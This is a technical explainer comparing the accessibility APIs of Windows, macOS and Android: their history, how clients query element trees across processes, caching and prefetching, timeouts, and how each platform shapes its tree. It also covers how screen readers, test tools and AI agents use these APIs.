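# Accessibility APIs as a data source for automation: Windows UI Automation, macOS Accessibility and Android Accessibility compared

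## What accessibility interfaces are and why automation software reads them

An accessibility API (application programming interface) is a set of operating-system functions that lets one program read and operate another program's user interface. Windows has UI Automation, macOS has an interface that developers call AX, after the prefix on its names, and Android has AccessibilityService. All three exist to support assistive technology, especially screen readers, which turn the contents of a display into speech or braille for people who cannot see it. Any other program with permission can use them too. Test tools, office automation, AI agents (programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps on a computer or phone) and some malware now read the same data.

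### How screen readers came to need an interface

Under text-based systems such as DOS, a screen reader could easily copy the displayed characters from a buffer in memory and speak them. Watson (2015), in *Accessibility APIs*, describes how this stopped working with graphical interfaces. OS/2, Windows and the Macintosh drew everything, including text, as a picture, so the memory behind the display held only pixels.

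Developers responded by having screen readers capture text as applications drew it. *Making the GUI Talk* (Schwerdtfeger, 1991), a BYTE magazine article by a developer on IBM's screen-reader project, describes what happens when an application asks the system to write "Hello World" in a window. The screen reader intercepts the low-level drawing command, works out the text's font, colours and position, removes whatever falls outside the window, and stores the rest in a database. Developers called this database an off-screen model, and the screen reader read aloud from it. Berkeley Systems had built one in 1989 for OutSpoken, its Macintosh screen reader.

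An off-screen model recorded what an application had drawn, but not what the drawing represented. Watson gives the example of a bordered rectangle containing text. A sighted person immediately recognizes a button, but a program needs complicated rules to do the same, and more rules to infer from a change in highlighting that the user has selected something. When an application introduced a new kind of control, blind users had to wait for the screen reader's makers to write rules for it and release a new version. The model also had to repeat the graphics engine's layout calculations independently, and its errors accumulated, sometimes causing a crash. Schwerdtfeger already saw that the method could not handle some cases, such as pictures in a drawing program or text drawn with lines instead of fonts. Schwerdtfeger wrote that off-screen models would need character recognition to read such text.

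All this work went into recovering facts that the application already had in memory. A program that draws a Cancel button usually has an object for that button, with a caption and a flag for whether it is enabled. Zehe recalls in *rethinking web accessibility on windows* that when Mozilla began producing the Firefox browser in the early 2000s, it reasoned that assistive software should not have to interpret a page the browser had already interpreted.

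With an accessibility API, the operating system sets a format in which applications describe their controls, so any screen reader can read them without custom code for each application. DO-IT, a University of Washington programme on disability and technology, pointed out this advantage in the first Windows version. The approach could save a lot of development time. According to Watson, three developers wrote a screen reader using Java's accessibility API in about five months, at a time when one based on an off-screen model typically took several years. The comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because that screen reader only had to handle Java programs.

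### The contents of the tree

The program that reads is the client, whether it is a screen reader, a test tool or an AI agent. The code in or beside an application that answers the client's questions is the provider. These are Microsoft's words, and Microsoft's *UI Automation Fundamentals* divides the whole of UI Automation along that line, with one API for each side. They fit the other two systems well enough. What a provider reports is a hierarchy of elements, the accessibility tree, in which each window, menu, button or line of text can have an entry. (Android calls an element a node.)

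The Run dialog in Windows, the small window in which a user types the name of a program to start, makes a good specimen, and CODE Magazine uses it to illustrate the tree. The desktop stands at the root, application windows hang beneath it, and the controls of each window hang beneath the window. With the text box empty, the main elements of the Run dialog look roughly like this:

| Role | Label | State | Actions |
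|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Run | in front | move, close |
| Combo box (a text box with a drop-down list) | Open: | enabled, empty | enter text, open the list |
| Button | OK | disabled | press, once enabled |
| Button | Cancel | enabled | press |
| Button | Browse… | enabled | press |

An element's role is the kind of control it is. Its label is text that describes its purpose. A control's visible text normally serves as its label, but the developer has to write one if the control shows only an icon. State covers whatever can change while the program runs, such as whether a box is ticked, whether a button is available and what a text field contains. Each element also has a bounding box, the rectangle defined by its position and size. Apple's *Accessibility Objects and the Accessibility Hierarchy* requires an element's size partly so that a screen reader can draw a ring around the element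 in focus. A program can also use the box to aim simulated mouse clicks.

An action is an operation that the client requests directly from the element, without using the mouse. Apple deliberately keeps actions generic. A Print button, like every other button, supports "press" and has no action called "print". A client can therefore learn from the list of actions that it can press the button, but it needs the label to learn what pressing it will do. Many problems in automation come from elements that have an action but no label.

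A screen reader reads the second row of the table aloud to a blind user as something like "Open, combo box". When someone who controls the computer by speech says "click Cancel", the speech program searches the tree for an element with that label. An automation script that has to press Cancel finds the button in much the same way. Android nodes carry similar information under other names. Google's *AccessibilityNodeInfo* lists a class name, text, screen bounds, flags for whether the node is enabled or clickable, and the actions it accepts.

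### Windows, macOS and Android

Microsoft was the first of the three, with Microsoft Active Accessibility, an add-on for Windows 95 that CODE Magazine dates to 1996 and Watson to 1997. It already had a tree of elements with names, roles and states, but it was rigid. Microsoft later explained that the list of roles dated from the time of Windows 95 and that no element could combine two of them. It also said that the interface could not describe the structure of a long text such as a web page, and that nobody could add a property without breaking the interface for existing programs.

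UI Automation, the successor, separates what a control is from what it can do. Each element has one control type, Microsoft's term for a role, and any number of control patterns, each a named set of properties and methods for one behaviour. In an example from Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview*, a combo box has one pattern for opening and closing its list and another for choosing from it. Sources disagree on when UI Automation began. CODE Magazine dates it to Windows Vista and version 3.0 of the .NET Framework, a Microsoft software library; Microsoft dates it to Windows XP, also through .NET; and Watson dates it to Windows 7. The first two are compatible, because that version of .NET came with Vista and also ran on XP. Windows 7, in 2009, brought a rewritten version that programs outside .NET could use properly, which probably explains Watson's date. Active Accessibility still exists, and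 Windows translates between the two interfaces in both directions, although Microsoft's *UI Automation and Active Accessibility* warns that the older model exposes less information and the match is incomplete.

Apple introduced its accessibility interface in 2002 with Mac OS X 10.2. *Accessibility APIs*, a set of slides by the Apple engineer Engber, describes how an assistive program can examine other applications, interact with them, and receive notifications from them. According to Apple's *Why Make Your App Accessible?*, the VoiceOver screen reader followed in version 10.4 and relies on this interface. Apple's *Accessibility Programming Guide for OS X* describes a change in version 10.10 that gave application developers a simpler way to supply accessibility information, closer to the one on the iPhone, while the older way continued to work.

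Android added its accessibility framework in version 1.6, in 2009. A client must be an accessibility service, a background program that starts only after the user turns it on in the device's settings. The system notifies the service of events, such as a button press or a change of focus, and the service can request the contents of the active window. Google's *AccessibilityService* reserves such services for helping people with disabilities, while Microsoft intends its own interface for automated test scripts as well.

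### Other programs that read the tree

Testing was the second use of accessibility interfaces. A test script has to find a button, press it and check the outcome, and a script that looks for a button labelled "OK" keeps working after a designer moves the button. In 2007, Apple engineers told outside developers that Apple's internal testing, its automation tool Automator and a new developer tool all used the accessibility APIs. They gave this as a reason to support accessibility, since describing an application properly for blind users also made it possible to automate.

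Robotic process automation, the trade name for software that does clerical work by operating ordinary office programs, uses the tree for similar reasons. A company may have an old accounts program with no API of its own. If the program's windows expose their fields in the tree, an automation tool can still find the invoice number box and fill it in.

AI agents are the newest clients, and they use the tree in different ways. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a report from April 2026, attributes the feature's quality to the way it reads the accessibility tree of any open Mac application, whereas most competing products combined screen recording with scripts. In October 2026 GitHub (2026) released a preview in which its Copilot assistant reads both "accessible app content and visual context" on macOS and Windows, partly to reach older software that people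 can operate only through its windows. Anthropic explains that Claude Code on the Mac instead sees the screen through the Screen Recording permission and uses the Accessibility permission to click, type and scroll.

OpenAI asks Mac users for the same two permissions as Anthropic does. The macOS Accessibility permission covers both reading the accessibility tree and sending clicks, so an agent's request for it does not show whether the agent reads the tree.

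Some of this work serves the people for whom the interfaces were made. *Are We There Yet?* (Ashok, 2026) reports a three-week diary study in which eight blind screen-reader users gave commands to an agent that operated desktop applications for them. Screenshots and interface trees were kept for analysis.

### Reading a tree and reading pixels

An agent that has only a screenshot of the Run dialog has to recognise that the rectangle containing "OK" is a button, infer from the paler lettering that the button is disabled, and estimate where its centre is in case it needs to click there. The accessibility tree gives the element's role (button), name (OK), state (disabled) and coordinates. It also lists the element's actions, which an agent can only guess from a screenshot. For example, coloured text may or may not be a link, and a person looking at the screen would have to try it to find out.

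Thota (2026), in *LUMOS*, applies this difference to agents. Colour helps a person recognise a button, but an agent needs the button's purpose, state, location and permitted actions, which the operating system often already has. LUMOS is a prototype for Windows and web browsers that turns the accessibility tree into a short text description with an identifier for each element. A language model reads the description and chooses one action on one identifier, the program carries it out, and the cycle repeats with a fresh reading. In one demonstration, the description of a Notepad window contains only a single text area, with its current contents and its bounding box. Thota expects lower costs and fewer misplaced clicks, but bases this mainly on reasoning, as the comparison with screenshot-based agents is largely a plan for future tests.

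As Thota acknowledges, screenshots still have the advantage of working on anything visible. A photograph, a chart or a game board may have no useful entry in the accessibility tree, and a red warning colour seldom does. An agent that works from pixels has to infer controls from their appearance, as the old off-screen models did, though modern vision models are far better at this than the hand-written rules of the 1990s. LUMOS uses vision only for windows where the tree fails.

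### Who supplies the metadata

The tree can fail because the operating system only passes along the metadata (roles, labels, states, positions and hierarchy) that the application supplies. For ordinary controls, most of this metadata requires no extra work from the developer. Apple's standard buttons and text fields provide it automatically, and UI Automation puts the caption of a traditional Windows button and the alternative text of a web image in the same label property. A developer who draws a control from scratch also has to write its description. On Android, Google lets the developer decide how such a control exposes its metadata.

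Apple illustrates the problem with a print button that shows a small printer and no text. If the developer writes no description, a screen reader can announce it only as "button", even though its role and position are correct and "press" works. A sighted user can recognise the printer, but a blind user does not know what the button will do, and neither does an agent that relies on the tree. Omissions like this are common, and no client can repair them through the accessibility API alone, because the API does not contain the missing words. Hammerspoon's *hs.axuielement* documentation states that the tool, which is used for scripting the Mac, can reach only the features and objects that an application's developers make available.

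A client receives the developer's mistakes as well as their omissions. On Windows, a label should match the text on the screen, but the developer has to keep them consistent. If a button now shows "Delete" but still has the label "Archive" from an earlier version, the client receives "Archive".

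## How a query travels from the automation program to an application

The text of a button's label, such as "Archive", is in the memory of the application that owns the button. Windows, macOS and Android run each application as a separate process and normally stop one process from reading another's memory, so the client has to make a cross-process call, in which it sends a request to the application's process and waits for the reply. These calls are much slower than reading the client's own memory, and a client may need thousands of them to read everything in a window.

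### Windows

A Windows client first creates a UI Automation object through COM (the Component Object Model), a Windows standard that lets separately written components call each other's functions. The client uses this object to get elements, such as the desktop or the control with keyboard focus. In sample code from CODE Magazine, the client gets the focused element and then calls `get_CurrentName` to read its label.

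That second call crosses into the application. CODE Magazine's *Windows Automation API 3.0 Overview* explains that UI Automation loads a core component into both processes, which manages the communication between them. The copy in the client sends the request, and the copy in the application passes the provider the number that identifies the Name property. The provider looks up the control's caption, and the text returns by the same route. To get the control type as well, the client has to make another cross-process call.

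According to *New accessibility model for Microsoft windows* (Haverty, 2004), written while Microsoft was still developing UI Automation, the system builds the tree on demand, starting from an element that the client specifies. An application can therefore provide one label without describing its whole window.

Many older controls contain no provider code, so Windows supplies a default provider or a proxy. For the traditional Win32 buttons and boxes, a default provider runs on the client's side of the boundary and gets the information it needs from the control. For an application that supports only Active Accessibility, a proxy translates between that model and UI Automation. A client can also register its own proxy, as CODE Magazine's sample does for every control whose class name contains "MYCUSTOMBUTTON". That proxy affects only that client's view, so a company that automates an old accounts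 program can describe its unusual buttons without changing the program.

Extra layers can slow the response to a query. UI Automation clients used to reach Chromium, the browser engine behind Chrome and Edge, through an emulation layer. According to Google's *Native UI Automation for Windows in Chromium*, clients now communicate with it directly, and tools that use UI Automation have become faster and more reliable.

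### macOS

A Mac client holds an AXUIElement, a reference to an object in another process. The reference does not contain the object's label, but it does identify the application that owns the object. Docs.rs' *axuielement 0.9.1*, the documentation of a Rust library, includes a function that returns that application's process number.

To read the label of a button with visible text, the client passes the reference and the attribute name "AXTitle" to `AXUIElementCopyAttributeValue`. macOS sends a message to the application, whose accessibility code returns a copy of the title. The role, enabled state and position each require a separate message. Apple's *AXAttributeConstants.h* (2004) notes that the set of attributes varies with the type of element, so the client may need one more message to get the list of attribute names if it doesn't already have it.

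The application's developer may have supplied this information in either of two ways, which Apple's *NSAccessibility* calls key-based (the older) and method-based (the newer). Clients send the same message in both cases.

### Android

An Android service requests a whole node instead of a label. The code published by the Android Open Source Project (2011) for the client side, together with the application-side code from the Android Open Source Project (2012), shows the full route:

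1. The service requests a node, for example the root of the active window. The thread that made the request (a thread is one line of execution within a process) stops and waits.
2. The system checks that the service is allowed to read the window, then passes the request to the application.
3. A background thread in the application receives the request and puts a message in the queue of the interface thread, which also draws the window and handles touches.
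4. When the interface thread reaches the message, it finds the control, checks that it is showing, and copies its text, class name, bounds and other details into a node. It corrects the coordinates if the user has magnified the display.
5. The application delivers the node through a callback that came with the request, and the waiting thread in the service continues.

On Android, the accessibility service receives a read-only copy of the node. It can read the copy's label, class name and bounds without further communication, so reading six properties of one node takes a single request, whereas the simplest code on Windows and macOS makes six.

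If a service requested a node from its own application on its own interface thread, step 4 would never happen, because the thread would be waiting for an answer that only it could produce. Android's client sends its process and thread IDs with each request so that the application can recognise this case and have the waiting thread do the work itself. On Windows, developers have to avoid the problem themselves. Microsoft's *UI Automation Threading Issues* warns that a client that reads its own windows from its interface thread can become very slow or stop responding, and recommends making all UI Automation calls from a separate thread. An automation tool can easily have this problem if it shows its own control panel on the desktop it is reading.

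### The cost of reading a whole window

Each cross-process call involves packing up a request, switching to the other process, waiting for the interface thread to become free, and sending back a reply. Most of the time this takes is the same whether the reply contains one label or a hundred, so the total time depends more on the number of calls than on the amount of text.

Suppose a window has 500 elements and a client wants six attributes of each. The size is realistic: *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system for computer-using agents, says that applications may expose hundreds or thousands of nodes. Suppose also that each call has a fixed cost of 1 millisecond, and that the application needs 0.02 milliseconds to produce each value. Both figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The total time is then

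*time = (number of calls × fixed cost) + (number of values × cost per value)*

The second part is always 3,000 × 0.02 = 60 milliseconds. The first depends on how many values fit in one reply:

| Method | Calls | Time if a call costs 1 ms | Time if a call costs 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute per call (simplest code on Windows and macOS) | 3,000 | 3,060 ms | 360 ms |
| One element per call (macOS with multiple-attribute reads, Android without prefetching) | 500 | 560 ms | 110 ms |
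| 50 elements per call (Android with prefetching) | 10 | 70 ms | 61 ms |
| All elements in one call (Windows with a cache request) | 1 | 61 ms | 60 ms |

Full batching makes the read 50 times faster with the higher fixed overhead, but only six times faster with the lower one, because the application's own work then takes up most of the time. The example understates the time the first method takes, since it leaves out the calls needed to get from one element to the next. A client that walks through the tree step by step on Windows or macOS would make at least several hundred more calls.

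The client often needs only part of a window, such as the Cancel button it has to press. It can request a search so that only the matches have to come back. On Windows, it calls `FindFirst` with a condition, such as a name or control type. Android's text search ignores case and accepts partial matches, so a search for "cancel" would also return "Cancel order". macOS has no general public equivalent, so clients usually walk the tree themselves.

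### Cache requests and remote operations on Windows

A cache request lists the properties the client wants, the elements it wants them for, and which view of the tree to use. The client passes this request along when it retrieves an element. According to *CacheHelper.cs*, a file in the .NET source code, the reply arrives flattened, and code in the client rebuilds it into a tree. From then on, the client reads each label with `CachedName`, which looks in the client's own memory, instead of `CurrentName`, which goes back to the provider.

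The list is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's *Caching UI Automation Properties and Control Patterns* explains that a request for an element's children does not include the element itself, and a request for a control pattern does not include that pattern's properties. A client can also choose to receive only the data, without working references to the elements. That may suit a screen reader that only reads names and control types aloud, but not an automation program that wants to press a button afterwards, because elements cached this way do not accept actions.

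Caching helps most with applications that have their own providers. Microsoft says the benefit is smaller for client-side stand-in providers, probably because a stand-in still has to query the old control piece by piece. Cached values are valid only until the interface changes, and then the client has to refresh them. It can do this efficiently by attaching a cache request to an event subscription, so that each notification arrives with fresh values. NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, keeps prefetched values only until the end of its current processing cycle.

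A cache request requires the client to know in advance what it wants, so it does not help much with a search in which each step depends on the previous answer, such as finding the next heading in a long document. Active Accessibility had a similar problem, and CODE Magazine calls it "chatty" and slow for clients in a separate process. Many developers of assistive software therefore loaded their own code into the target application, where it could read everything without crossing a process boundary. CODE Magazine describes the risk and complexity of doing this as extremely high. It says UI Automation in Windows 7 is "400% or faster" than Active Accessibility in some unspecified scenarios when both work from outside the application.

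Recent versions of Windows have a safer way to do the work inside the application. In a remote operation, the client sends a short program written in a restricted set of instructions. The provider's side runs it, including any loops and decisions, and returns only the result. NV Access' *Implement support for writing UI Automation Remote Operations natively in NVDA* reports that jumping from the top of a 160-page Word document to a heading at the bottom took about 4 seconds without remote operations and about 0.13 seconds with them. The document and application were the same in both cases, so the difference is a good estimate of the time spent on repeated crossings between client and provider.

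Microsoft published a helper library for remote operations, but NV Access found that it required C++, added 16 minutes to NVDA's build time, and no longer seemed to be maintained. The low-level instructions had little public documentation. NV Access wrote its own layer in Python and, according to a related change, keeps older methods for versions of Windows before 11. An automation tool that supports those versions would also need two sets of code.

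### Multiple-attribute reads on macOS

On macOS, `AXUIElementCopyMultipleAttributeValues` takes one element and a list of attribute names, and returns all the values together. In the worked example, this reduces the number of calls from 3,000 to 500. Apple's public interface has no equivalent of a cache request that covers a whole branch of the tree, so a large window still needs hundreds of messages.

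Some attributes accept an argument, which lets the application do a little of the selecting. For example, a client can request one range of characters from a long text instead of all of it. According to Hammerspoon, which lists the known attributes of this kind, most have very little documentation, and application developers can add their own. A client written for one application may gain a lot from these attributes, but a general-purpose agent cannot count on finding them.

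### Prefetching on Android

Android sends whole nodes, and prefetching adds neighbouring nodes to those the service requested. The service can choose to prefetch ancestors, siblings or descendants, and it can set the order in which Android collects descendants. The Android Open Source Project limits each request to 50 prefetched nodes. Android's client code stores them in a cache, which it checks first on later requests. It updates the cache as events arrive and skips prefetching while a window is scrolling, presumably because the nodes would soon be out of date.

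Like any large batch, prefetching also ties up the interface thread, which cannot do anything else while it builds nodes. According to a later change by the Android Open Source Project, slow prefetching delayed the requests that users were waiting for and made accessibility services noticeably sluggish, especially on web pages. A new request can now interrupt prefetching. The application first checks whether the nodes it has already collected answer the new request, which may save it from running slow code again.

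Interruptible prefetching suits a screen reader, because its user wants the next item immediately. Waiting for prefetching to finish may be better for a program that needs the full contents of the window, and Android has a flag that makes prefetching uninterruptible.

### Measured times

Few published timings include both the application and the machine. The clearest figures come from Linux, which has its own accessibility interface, so they give only a rough idea of the delay on Windows, macOS and Android. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) measured AI agents on OSWorld, a collection of computer tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. Generating the accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, and much longer in applications with many elements, such as the LibreOffice office suite. Both hidden and visible elements added to the time. An agent that reads the tree before each of 20 steps would spend between one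 and almost nine minutes reading it.

The evidence for Windows is mostly anecdotal. In *UIA spying is fairly slow*, WesGrey describes using the office-automation tool Blue Prism with the tax program Longview Tax on an unspecified machine. Blue Prism could take 10 to 15 seconds to confirm that an element was present and another 10 to 15 seconds to click it. Changing the attributes used in the search made no difference. The tool may have been searching a large tree one element at a time, since 10 seconds is enough for 10,000 calls at 1 millisecond each. The tax program may instead have been slow to reply, and the post doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

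### Busy and hung applications

The interface thread usually has to produce the reply. If it is busy opening a large file, or has hung, the client's call does not return until a time limit expires.

Windows sets two time limits on a query. UI Automation waits two seconds by default for a provider to return an element, according to Microsoft's *IUIAutomation2::get_ConnectionTimeout method*. The default for information about an element is 20 seconds, because a provider may have to process hundreds of elements to answer one request. Clients have been able to change both limits since Windows 8. Windows 10 version 1809 added an option, off by default, to adjust the limits when a provider stops responding. When the time runs out, the client gets an error code. According to Microsoft's *Error Codes*, it gets a different code if the provider explicitly does not support a property, so a Windows client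 can tell an unsupported property from a slow application.

On macOS the error is less informative. Tatum (2010), in *kAXErrorCannotComplete timeout value*, described a client on Mac OS X 10.6 that received the error "cannot complete" after about five seconds, although the application did perform the requested action after the client had stopped waiting. The error can have other causes, so the client could not safely assume that the application was only slow. Someone replied suggesting `AXUIElementSetMessagingTimeout`, which changes how long the client waits. A longer timeout helps when an application is slow, but not when it has hung.

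Android stops waiting for the application after five seconds and returns no error. A request for a node returns nothing, and a search returns an empty list. A search that runs properly but finds no match also returns an empty list, so a script looking for "Cancel" cannot distinguish a missing button from a frozen application. A request to perform an action returns "false", but the action can still happen later, because the message may still be in the interface thread's queue and Android's client code does not withdraw it.

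For automation, the late action is the most dangerous of these outcomes. A script that presses Send, receives an error and retries may send the message twice. It is safer to first reread the window for signs that the original press worked.

Timeouts also add up. If an application hangs at the start of the 3,000-call read in the example, and the client waits five seconds for each attribute before trying the next, the read takes more than four hours. A sensible client stops after the first timeout or two and treats the application as unavailable.

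A client can slow down the application it queries. Microsoft's *Using a Custom AutomationPeer in Cases of UIA Related Performance Degradation* (2013) lists fixes for applications built with Windows Presentation Foundation, a Microsoft interface toolkit, including one for a fault that made an application unresponsive when accessibility clients were in use. A developer who has no such client running may therefore not notice that the application freezes when an automation tool reads it.

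## How each system arranges screen elements into a tree

Windows puts the whole desktop in a single tree, macOS has a separate tree for each application, and Android has one for each window. All three leave out many interface objects, because most of those objects only position other objects and would mean nothing to a screen-reader user.

### Windows: one tree with three views

The UI Automation tree starts at the desktop, so a client can work down from there to any element in any open window. The tree is made up of fragments. Microsoft's *UI Automation Tree Overview* describes a fragment as a complete branch from one interface toolkit, usually with a window at the top. The provider handles movement between elements inside its fragment, and UI Automation handles movement between fragments. A client can cross these boundaries without special handling, but the branches on either side may be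 structured quite differently because each toolkit builds its controls in its own way.

The differences are clearest in the raw view, which contains every element and closely follows the application's internal structure. A button made with Windows Presentation Foundation has a different raw view from a traditional Win32 button. Windows derives two smaller views from the raw view, using two properties that the provider sets on each element:

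| View | Condition for an element to be included | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | Everything, including panels used only for layout |
| Control | `IsControlElement` is true | Controls, toolbars, menus, status bars, informative pictures, text in dialogs |
| Content | `IsControlElement` and `IsContentElement` are both true | Items that can take keyboard focus, values in a list, text that is not just a label |

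In the Run dialog, for example, the word "Open:" is static text and belongs in the control view. It only labels the combo box, so it should not appear in the content view.

Microsoft expects screen readers to mainly use the content view and test tools to mainly use the control view. The content view presents a combo box and a list box in the same way, as a collection of items to choose from, and leaves out the fact that a combo box opens and closes. An automation script often needs that information, because it may have to open the list before it can choose an item.

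A client can narrow any view further, such as to enabled controls or the direct children of the desktop. Which elements appear in the two smaller views depends on the provider, so if a developer wrongly sets `IsControlElement` to false for a working button, it disappears from both. The button remains in the raw view, which is worth checking when an expected control seems to be missing.

### macOS: one tree for each application

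A Mac client has to choose an application first and pass its process ID to `AXUIElementCreateApplication`, which returns a reference to the top element of that application's tree. There is no desktop element above it, so to read everything on the screen, a client has to list the running applications and read each tree separately.

The application's windows and its menu bar are directly below the top element. Apple's "children" attribute returns both, while "windows" returns only the windows. The client then requests the children of each element in turn until it reaches buttons and text fields. Some attributes link elements in different parts of the tree. For example, if an application lists documents in one pane and shows the selected document in another, the developer can link the two panes so that a client can go directly from one to the other. The menu bar usually includes the items of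 closed menus, so a client can find Save in the File menu without opening the menu.

Applications can mark an object as "ignored", which keeps it out of the tree that clients receive. Apple's documentation of its older, key-based interface gives two common cases:

- A window has a content view that holds everything else. When a client requests the window's children, it gets the content view's children instead.
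- A standard button consists of a control object and a cell object that does most of the work. The client sees only the cell. Tables are different, because one table can contain many cells, so the table itself stays in the tree.

An ignored object still connects the objects above and below it inside the application, but macOS has no equivalent of the raw view where a client could find it. This matters most for custom-drawn controls, because in the key-based interface a custom view is ignored unless its developer changes the setting. A custom-drawn button may therefore be missing from the tree, which is worse for a client than a button with no label.

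### Android: one tree for each window

Google's *AccessibilityWindowInfo* describes the contents of an Android screen as a collection of window trees with no root window. The on-screen keyboard is one window, an application is another, and system controls such as the split-screen divider have their own.

A service can most simply start from the root node of the active window, which is the window the user is touching or, if the user is not touching one, the window with input focus. Until Android 5.0, a service could query only the active window. According to Ganov's *Added accessibility APIs for introspecting interactive windows*, the note accompanying the code that changed this, services could not read the suggestions that drop down from a text box or tell when the keyboard appeared. A screen reader also could not inspect a window that the user tapped if that window could not take focus,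 because the user's finger had left the screen and the window was no longer active by the time the screen reader queried it.

Android accessibility services can now request a list of windows, with the topmost first. The list includes only windows that a sighted user could interact with. If a dialog blocks everything behind it, the list includes the dialog but not the windows it blocks. The window with input focus is always included, however, because the user can still type into it. A pop-up window can also have an anchor, the node in another window that it belongs to. A service can use the anchor to identify which text box a list of suggestions came from.

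Reading the window list requires a special flag as well as permission to read window content. Google's *AccessibilityServiceInfo* states that the list is empty without the flag, so a developer who forgets it could easily conclude that the screen has no windows.

### Views that Android leaves out

Android interfaces are made up of objects called views. By default, a service receives nodes only for views that are important for accessibility. The developer can mark a view as important or unimportant, mark it and everything below it as unimportant, or let Android decide.

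Google explains the reason for the filter using a grid of nine items. A developer could build it from three rows inside a column, three columns inside a row, or a single grid layout. The user sees nine evenly spaced items in each case, so the layout objects are normally unimportant and the filter removes them. Android still returns the root of a window when it is unimportant.

Android leaves out nodes for views that are not important for accessibility when a service is written for Android 4.1 or later, unless the service sets `FLAG_INCLUDE_NOT_IMPORTANT_VIEWS`. The service can turn this flag on or off while running. Each node has a property showing whether its view is important, so a service that receives all the nodes can still separate the two kinds.

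The flag is useful when a developer has hidden something by mistake, but it also brings back things the developer hid for good reason, such as a page behind a menu drawn in the same window. The service then receives events from the unimportant views as well as their nodes. Trying the default tree first and using the flag only when an expected control is missing avoids most of these extra nodes and events.

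### Virtual nodes

On Android, a single view can be represented by many nodes. If an application draws a month's calendar as one view, Android by default reports only one object, and a service cannot find the 17th. With the *AccessibilityNodeProvider* class, the developer can describe the view as a tree of virtual nodes, such as one for each day with that day's events below it.

The developer gives each virtual node a number. When a service requests a node, the developer's code receives its number, creates the node and sets its parent, actions and screen position. When the service performs an action, the same code receives the node's number and handles the action. In Google's sample, scrolling up on a virtual node moves the calendar to the previous month.

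The accessibility service can treat these virtual nodes like any others, but all of their contents depend on the developer's code. Android can look up the position of an ordinary view, but the developer has to calculate the position of a virtual day in a calendar. If the calculation is wrong, a simulated tap on the node labelled 17 may land on the 18th. A semantic action avoids this problem because it uses the node's ID instead of its position. Windows and Mac developers can also report elements that have no separate object behind them.

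### Merged nodes in Jetpack Compose

Jetpack Compose, Google's newer toolkit for building Android interfaces, draws the interface and also keeps a tree of what its parts mean. Google's *Semantics* calls this the semantics tree. The tree omits parts with no meaning of their own, such as spacers.

This tree has two versions. In Google's example, a Like button contains a heart icon, a spacer and the word "Like". The unmerged version puts the text in a separate node below the button, while the merged version includes it in the button's single node. Any element that responds to clicks merges its contents automatically, and developers can request the same for other groups, such as an author's picture, name and date.

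Merging stops at any element that also merges its own contents. Google's *Merging and clearing* gives the example of an article in a list, where tapping the row opens the article. The row absorbs its thumbnail and text, but the bookmark button inside it remains a separate node, so a client can still distinguish opening the article from bookmarking it.

Google's testing framework uses the merged tree by default, whereas accessibility services get the unmerged tree and do their own merging. In a discussion on Kotlin Slack, someone working on Compose explained that the toolkit passes on the developer's merge setting by marking the node as focusable by a screen reader. TalkBack, Android's screen reader, then combines the contents. For a button called "Like", an automation client that skips this step may find a clickable node with no text and, below it, a text node that is not clickable, even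 though the developer's own test for the button would still pass.

Developers can also remove information from the tree. One Compose function hides part of the tree from accessibility services but keeps it available to tests, and another clears the information for all clients. Google advises developers to clear information only when necessary, partly because AI agents may use it to understand the screen.

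### One toolbar in six trees

An example toolbar has three buttons, Save, Print and Share, each showing an icon and a word. On Windows and Android, the application builds it from a toolbar, a layout row, three buttons, three icons and three pieces of text, making 11 objects on four levels. On the Mac, the application uses standard buttons, whose cells draw both the icon and the word. The developer has marked the icons as decorative and the toolbar as important, and the Windows provider treats the icons and words as parts of the buttons.

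| Tree | Elements | Levels | Location of the word "Save" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, raw view | 11 | 4 | Button's label, and a text element below the button |
| Windows, control view | 4 | 2 | Button's label |
| macOS | 4 | 2 | Button's title |
| Android, default | 7 | 3 | Text node below the button |
| Android, with unimportant views | 11 | 4 | Text node below the button |
| Compose, merged tree for tests | 4 | 2 | Button |

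These counts follow from the assumptions, and a real toolkit could easily add another container or two. With these counts, a script that finds Save as "the first child of the first child of the toolbar" would work in the Windows raw view but fail in the control view, where the Save button is the toolbar's first child. On Android, the same path would lead to the word "Save" with the default filter and to the Save button when the service includes unimportant views.

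Programs that support several systems usually convert the trees into a common format. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents on desktops, phones and the web, gives every node an identifier, a type, visible text, a selector, a bounding box, and flags for whether it is enabled, focused or active. An agent can then refer to an element the same way on every system. Shen and colleagues still found that coverage and noise varied between platforms, and they used screenshots for their main experiments.

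### The size and depth of real trees

*Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to generate accessibility trees for Mac applications from screenshots. It reports an average of 192 elements and a depth of 7 for macOS screens, compared with about 22 elements and a depth of 3 for Android and iOS screens. By this count, a Mac screen has almost nine times as many elements as a phone screen, but its tree is only a little more than twice as deep.

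The averages depend on how Muryn and colleagues counted. They treat the window as the root, so the Mac figure presumably leaves out the menu bar, which can contain hundreds of items. Settings such as Android's filter for unimportant views could also change the phone figure considerably.

The difference in size still affects how clients read and use the trees. A phone screen with 22 nodes fits within the 50 nodes that Android can prefetch for one request. A Mac client needs at least 192 messages to read a typical screen, even if it gets all of each element's attributes at once. Agents often shorten desktop trees before passing them to a language model, partly because of their size.

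A shallow tree may mean that the interface is simple, or that its developer did not group anything. In one of the Screen2AX datasets, the number of groups per screenshot peaks at about 20 and again at about 80. Screen2AX attributes the lower peak partly to simple applications and partly to developers who left out explicit structure. A client that receives a long, flat list of buttons has to work out from their positions which ones belong together.

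### Lists that are only partly loaded

Many list controls save memory by keeping full information only for the rows on the screen, which Microsoft's *Working with Virtualized Items* calls virtualization. If an accounting program has 5,000 invoices but shows only 30 at a time, the other 4,970 rows are not in the tree, so an ordinary search for one of them finds nothing.

UI Automation has two control patterns for this situation, one for the list and one for its items. Microsoft's *Implementing the UI Automation ItemContainer Control Pattern* describes how they work together:

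1. The client asks the list for an item with a particular property, such as the name "Invoice 4127".
2. If the item is not loaded, the list returns a placeholder, which supports only the pattern for loading it.
3. The client calls `Realize` on the placeholder.
4. The list loads the item, and a full element becomes available.

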